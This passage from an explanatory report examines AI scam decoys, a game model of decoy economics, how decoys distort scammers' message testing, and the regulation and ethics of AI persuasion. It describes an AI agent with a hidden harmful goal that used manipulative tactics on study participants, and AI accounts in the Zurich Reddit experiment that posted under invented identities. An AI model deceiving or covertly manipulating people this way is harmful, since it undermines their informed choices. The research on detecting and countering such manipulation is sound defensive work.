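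Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. It therefore covers all three parts of the loop, and one regulator would receive evidence from different industries through the reporting duty. But most of the duties apply only from 31 March 2027, according to Zhang, so there are no results yet.

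### Decoy victims

A decoy victim is a false target, now often an AI system, that answers a scammer and keeps the conversation going. It can waste the scammer's time, collect bank account details and, in principle, feed false responses into the loop. People have done this by hand for years, which is known as scambaiting. For *Beyond the Prank* (2026), Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues interviewed 17 volunteers who bait technical support scammers. Many cared most about gathering evidence and reporting it, though the researchers note that the wider impact of scambaiting is hard to measure.

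*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system that converses with scammers who run slow scams such as romance baiting. The researchers invented 37 people with jobs, families, hobbies and synthetic selfies, gave them social media accounts and waited for strangers to write. During seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system held conversations with 568 of them. Excluding the shortest exchanges, conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. The scammers sent about twice as many messages as the decoys.

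Scammers typically shared cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts only after about 70 messages, so a decoy they recognised early would have missed these details. Running the language model cost about $2 a day at peak use, but people still had to approve the first ten interactions with each contact. Spokoyny and colleagues tested whether the system could sustain such conversations, not whether the scammers earned less or learned the wrong lessons.

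*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes an earlier system that emailed known scammers over five months. It reports that 48.7% of 2,638 addresses replied, and that about 32% of those who replied disclosed financial details such as a bank account. That is roughly 15% of all the addresses, which is useful to banks because they can then freeze the accounts. The lead researcher works at Cybera, a company that does this kind of work commercially.

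The Australian company Apate runs decoys on a much larger scale. Phone companies divert suspected scam calls to its bots, and Apate also spreads decoy phone numbers for scammers to find. CommBank uses the resulting intelligence in its fraud controls. The bank announced that the bots had taken hundreds of thousands of calls and helped to generate near real-time alerts and blocks (CommBank, 2025). James Roberts, who runs the bank's fraud group, argued that the bots take up time scammers could otherwise spend targeting Australians.

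By October 2026, the bots had handled 2.5 million conversations and taken up 17 years of scammers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Apate Completes $8.15 Million Seed Round for Scam-Engagement AI* (2026). That is about three and a half minutes per conversation. Macquarie University's *Scamming the scammers*, an early account of the project, gives an earlier average of five minutes and a goal of 40. The average was lower in the pilot with the phone company TPG. Zhang reports more than 280,000 diverted calls and a little over 100 days of scammers' time, or about half a minute per call, although one call lasted 54 minutes.

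Seventeen years of continuous conversation equals about 75 people working full time for a year, which is a real loss to scammers but a small one for an industry with large compounds. The loss is smaller still if AI systems make the calls, because a minute of machine time costs very little. In that case, the bank details may be worth more than the wasted time.

### Decoys as a burden on the scammer's business

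Decoys could also make fraud less profitable by making real victims harder to find, an argument that *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* (2022) attributes to the security researcher Cormac Herley. A scammer has to spend time on everyone who seems promising, so even a modest number of decoys could use up much of that time.

Satyam and colleagues turned the idea into a game between a scammer and someone who may be either a victim or a decoy. After each message, the scammer revises the probability p that the other person is a real victim:

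new p = p × P(signal | victim) / [p × P(signal | victim) + (1 − p) × P(signal | decoy)]

Suppose the scammer is 70% sure that the target is a real victim, then receives an odd answer that a decoy is twice as likely as a victim to give. The probability that the target is a victim falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 54%. The scammer then decides whether to continue, ask a test question or give up.

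In the simulations, the scammer began to lose money when decoys made up between 55% and 60% of conversations. Reaching that share would take far fewer decoys than the number of real people contacted, because the model starts after first contact, and decoys can answer every message while few real people do. If a fraudster writes to 100,000 people and 1% reply, about 1,400 decoys would make up 58% of the conversations.

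The threshold is less certain than the mechanism, because Satyam and colleagues chose most of the payoffs and did not test the result in the field. In their standard case, scammers got payments from 53% of the real victims they talked to, which seems very high for strangers who have only replied. A lower success rate would reduce the number of decoys needed to make scamming unprofitable, while cheaper conversations would increase it.

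In the model, a scammer could also counter decoys by contacting more people. When the scammer contacted eight times as many people and the number of decoys stayed the same, average earnings per conversation rose from 27 to 52 units. Sending limits would therefore make decoys more effective by preventing scammers from diluting them. Making decoys more convincing as victims more than doubled the share of decoy conversations that yielded bank details, but it did not reduce the scammer's earnings.

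### Whether decoys corrupt what an operator learns

A campaign loop uses replies as evidence about people, so false replies from decoys could lead it to choose worse messages. The damage depends on how the decoys behave. Suppose the charity fraudster compares two appeals by reply rate, and one contact in ten is a decoy.

| Behaviour of decoys | Replies to weaker appeal | Replies to better appeal |
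|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 20% | 24% |
| Answer everything | 28% | 31.6% |
| Answer only the weaker appeal | 28% | 21.6% |

If decoys answer every contact, the more effective appeal still gets more replies, but the difference is harder to detect, so the fraudster needs about 2,600 contacts per version instead of 1,700. Decoys would have to answer the weaker appeal more often to make the fraudster choose it. Their owner would need to see both versions, work out which is weaker and coordinate the answers. A phone company with thousands of decoy numbers might manage this, but a volunteer with one inbox could not.

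A fraudster who counts payments is much harder to mislead, because decoys do not pay. If one contact in ten is a decoy, a test comparing payment rates of 1% and 1.2% will see 0.9% and 1.08% instead, and will need only about 11% more contacts. Decoys therefore do most damage to optimisation loops that rely on quick signs of interest. They could force operators to go back to counting payments, which are slower to collect and which banks can block.

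So far, this corruption has only been inferred. Neither CHATTERBOX nor the published accounts of Apate measured whether scammers changed their scripts because of decoys, or whether any new scripts worked less well on real people. Researchers could measure the effect in the consenting-panel experiment suggested earlier by adding decoy replies to the data in half the runs, then testing the final messages from both halves on new participants.

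Operators can also learn to recognise decoys. Most of the scammers in the CHATTERBOX conversations asked questions to check that the other person was real, and a fifth asked for a selfie. Some gave a code word that Nigerian scammers use to identify one another, and the decoy asked what it meant. An operator who recorded which accounts never paid could train a filter to avoid them.

Decoys can also harm people. Someone who misdials may end up talking to a machine, which is why Spokoyny and colleagues never made the first contact and ended any conversation that did not look like a scam. The scammer may also be a trafficked worker with a quota to meet, who could face violence if a decoy wastes their week. This is a reason to prefer decoys that find bank accounts quickly over those that only keep people talking.

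### Showing people the tactics

The target can also interrupt a conversation loop by recognising the system's tactics. In October 2026, Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*). They recruited 488 Americans who wanted advice on everyday subjects, such as managing money. All of them talked to the same AI agent, which had a hidden, harmful goal related to the subject and could use 17 tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

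After the agent's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary kept count across the conversation. The other 250 participants saw an ordinary chat window.

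Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, on a 100-point scale, before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, and those with the interface moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 8 to 16 points. People with the interface also found the advice more biased and were less inclined to follow it, although their intentions changed less than their opinion of the agent.

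The result shows that a warning can work even when the agent keeps adapting, but not which part of the interface helped. A single notice that the chatbot might be manipulative could have produced much of the effect. To test this, Smith and colleagues would need a third group that received only the notice. They would also need an honest agent with occasional false labels to find out how often the interface makes people reject good advice.

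The bigger obstacle is that the labels came from the agent's own plan, in which it named the tactic before writing each reply, and no scammer will share such a plan. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels agreed with those of two human judges barely more often than chance would predict, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other. For now, such an interface suits companies that host an assistant and can read its instructions and reasoning, such as the operator of a shop's chatbot.

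About 40% of messages from participants with the interface continued the conversation without resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the agent about its motives. These participants were still much harder to persuade, but an operator might not have noticed this from their replies.

### Manipulation under European AI law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban applies to an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

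- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The main ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company cannot escape it just by showing that it never intended the distortion. That could matter for loops that become manipulative while optimising for engagement. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, and ordinary, lawful advertising is not treated as manipulative in itself.

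A long conversation with one deceptive chatbot fits these conditions fairly well. A campaign loop is harder to fit because the operator may spread it over a general-purpose model, a mailing service and a spreadsheet. The model writes polite variants of a message on request, the mailing service delivers them and a person picks the most effective one. It is unclear which of these is the AI system that uses a manipulative technique. Each message may also cause only a small loss, such as a £5 donation, even if the campaign takes £500,000 in total.

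This gap hardly matters for the false charity, because fraud is already a crime. It matters more for a lawful business whose tests gradually favour whatever works on anxious or indebted customers. A regulator who read only one message might see ordinary advertising. To prove that the business exploited vulnerability, the regulator would need the rejected versions, the results for different groups and the reasons for each change. A law aimed at campaign loops could require large advertisers to keep these records and produce them in an investigation.

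The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to AI developers. Those that sign it agree to assess their most capable models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and it gives particular attention to exchanges over several turns. OpenAI signed the code after removing persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework, so in Europe it still has to consider manipulation.

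Because the code refers to large populations, it fits campaign loops better than most company frameworks do. But the developer assesses the model, usually before release, and does not track what each customer does with it. An assessment based on single conversations would also miss what a model could gain from repeated testing and revision, as it would under the company frameworks.

### Consent to being tested

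From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a secret persuasion experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one version, a model guessed the user's age, sex, politics and other traits from earlier posts and tailored the argument to them. In another, the researchers had trained the model on comments that had already changed people's minds, which made this version a training loop.

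The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, and its users did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards. A university ethics committee had advised them in advance to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. Their draft had reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

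The Zurich researchers reasonably argued that the question was important and that people who knew about the AI would have behaved differently. But ethics boards normally allow deception only if the risk is low and there is no workable alternative, and they usually require researchers to explain it to participants afterwards. In the week-long messaging study by Gressel and colleagues, people had at least agreed to take part in research and to talk to strangers. The political persuasion experiments recruited paid volunteers and still measured large effects. The Zurich team could have done the same, with some loss of realism.

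Users of r/changemyview had invited attempts to change their minds, but they had not agreed to be told false life stories or to have a machine guess their personal traits. Both practices would have been objectionable even if the researchers had collected no data.

A consent rule for commercial testing might exempt comparisons between messages that a company could acceptably send to everyone. Companies run thousands of A/B tests without asking, and asking before each one would burden people with constant requests. If a charity may send either of two honest letters to all its supporters, sending each letter to half of them and counting the gifts does them little additional harm. Requiring consent for the comparison could leave people with the worse letter, because the charity would not learn which one was better.

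That defence weakens when the system can write new versions and keep whatever gets results, because nobody may have judged the winning version acceptable before people received it. It fails when the test depends on deception or seeks out people in distress. A workable rule could exempt ordinary tests but require consent and independent review when a company tests false identities, infers sensitive traits to persuade people, or optimises for an outcome likely to harm the participants. The company would also have to stop the test if the system began to produce these methods on its own.

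Academic researchers already face some of these requirements, while a company can often run the same test under its general terms of service. This difference is hard to justify from the participant's point of view, since a fake friendship is just as deceptive when its purpose is sales. A consent rule would let regulators act against lawful businesses before their tests caused losses large enough to count as fraud, though it would not stop criminals.
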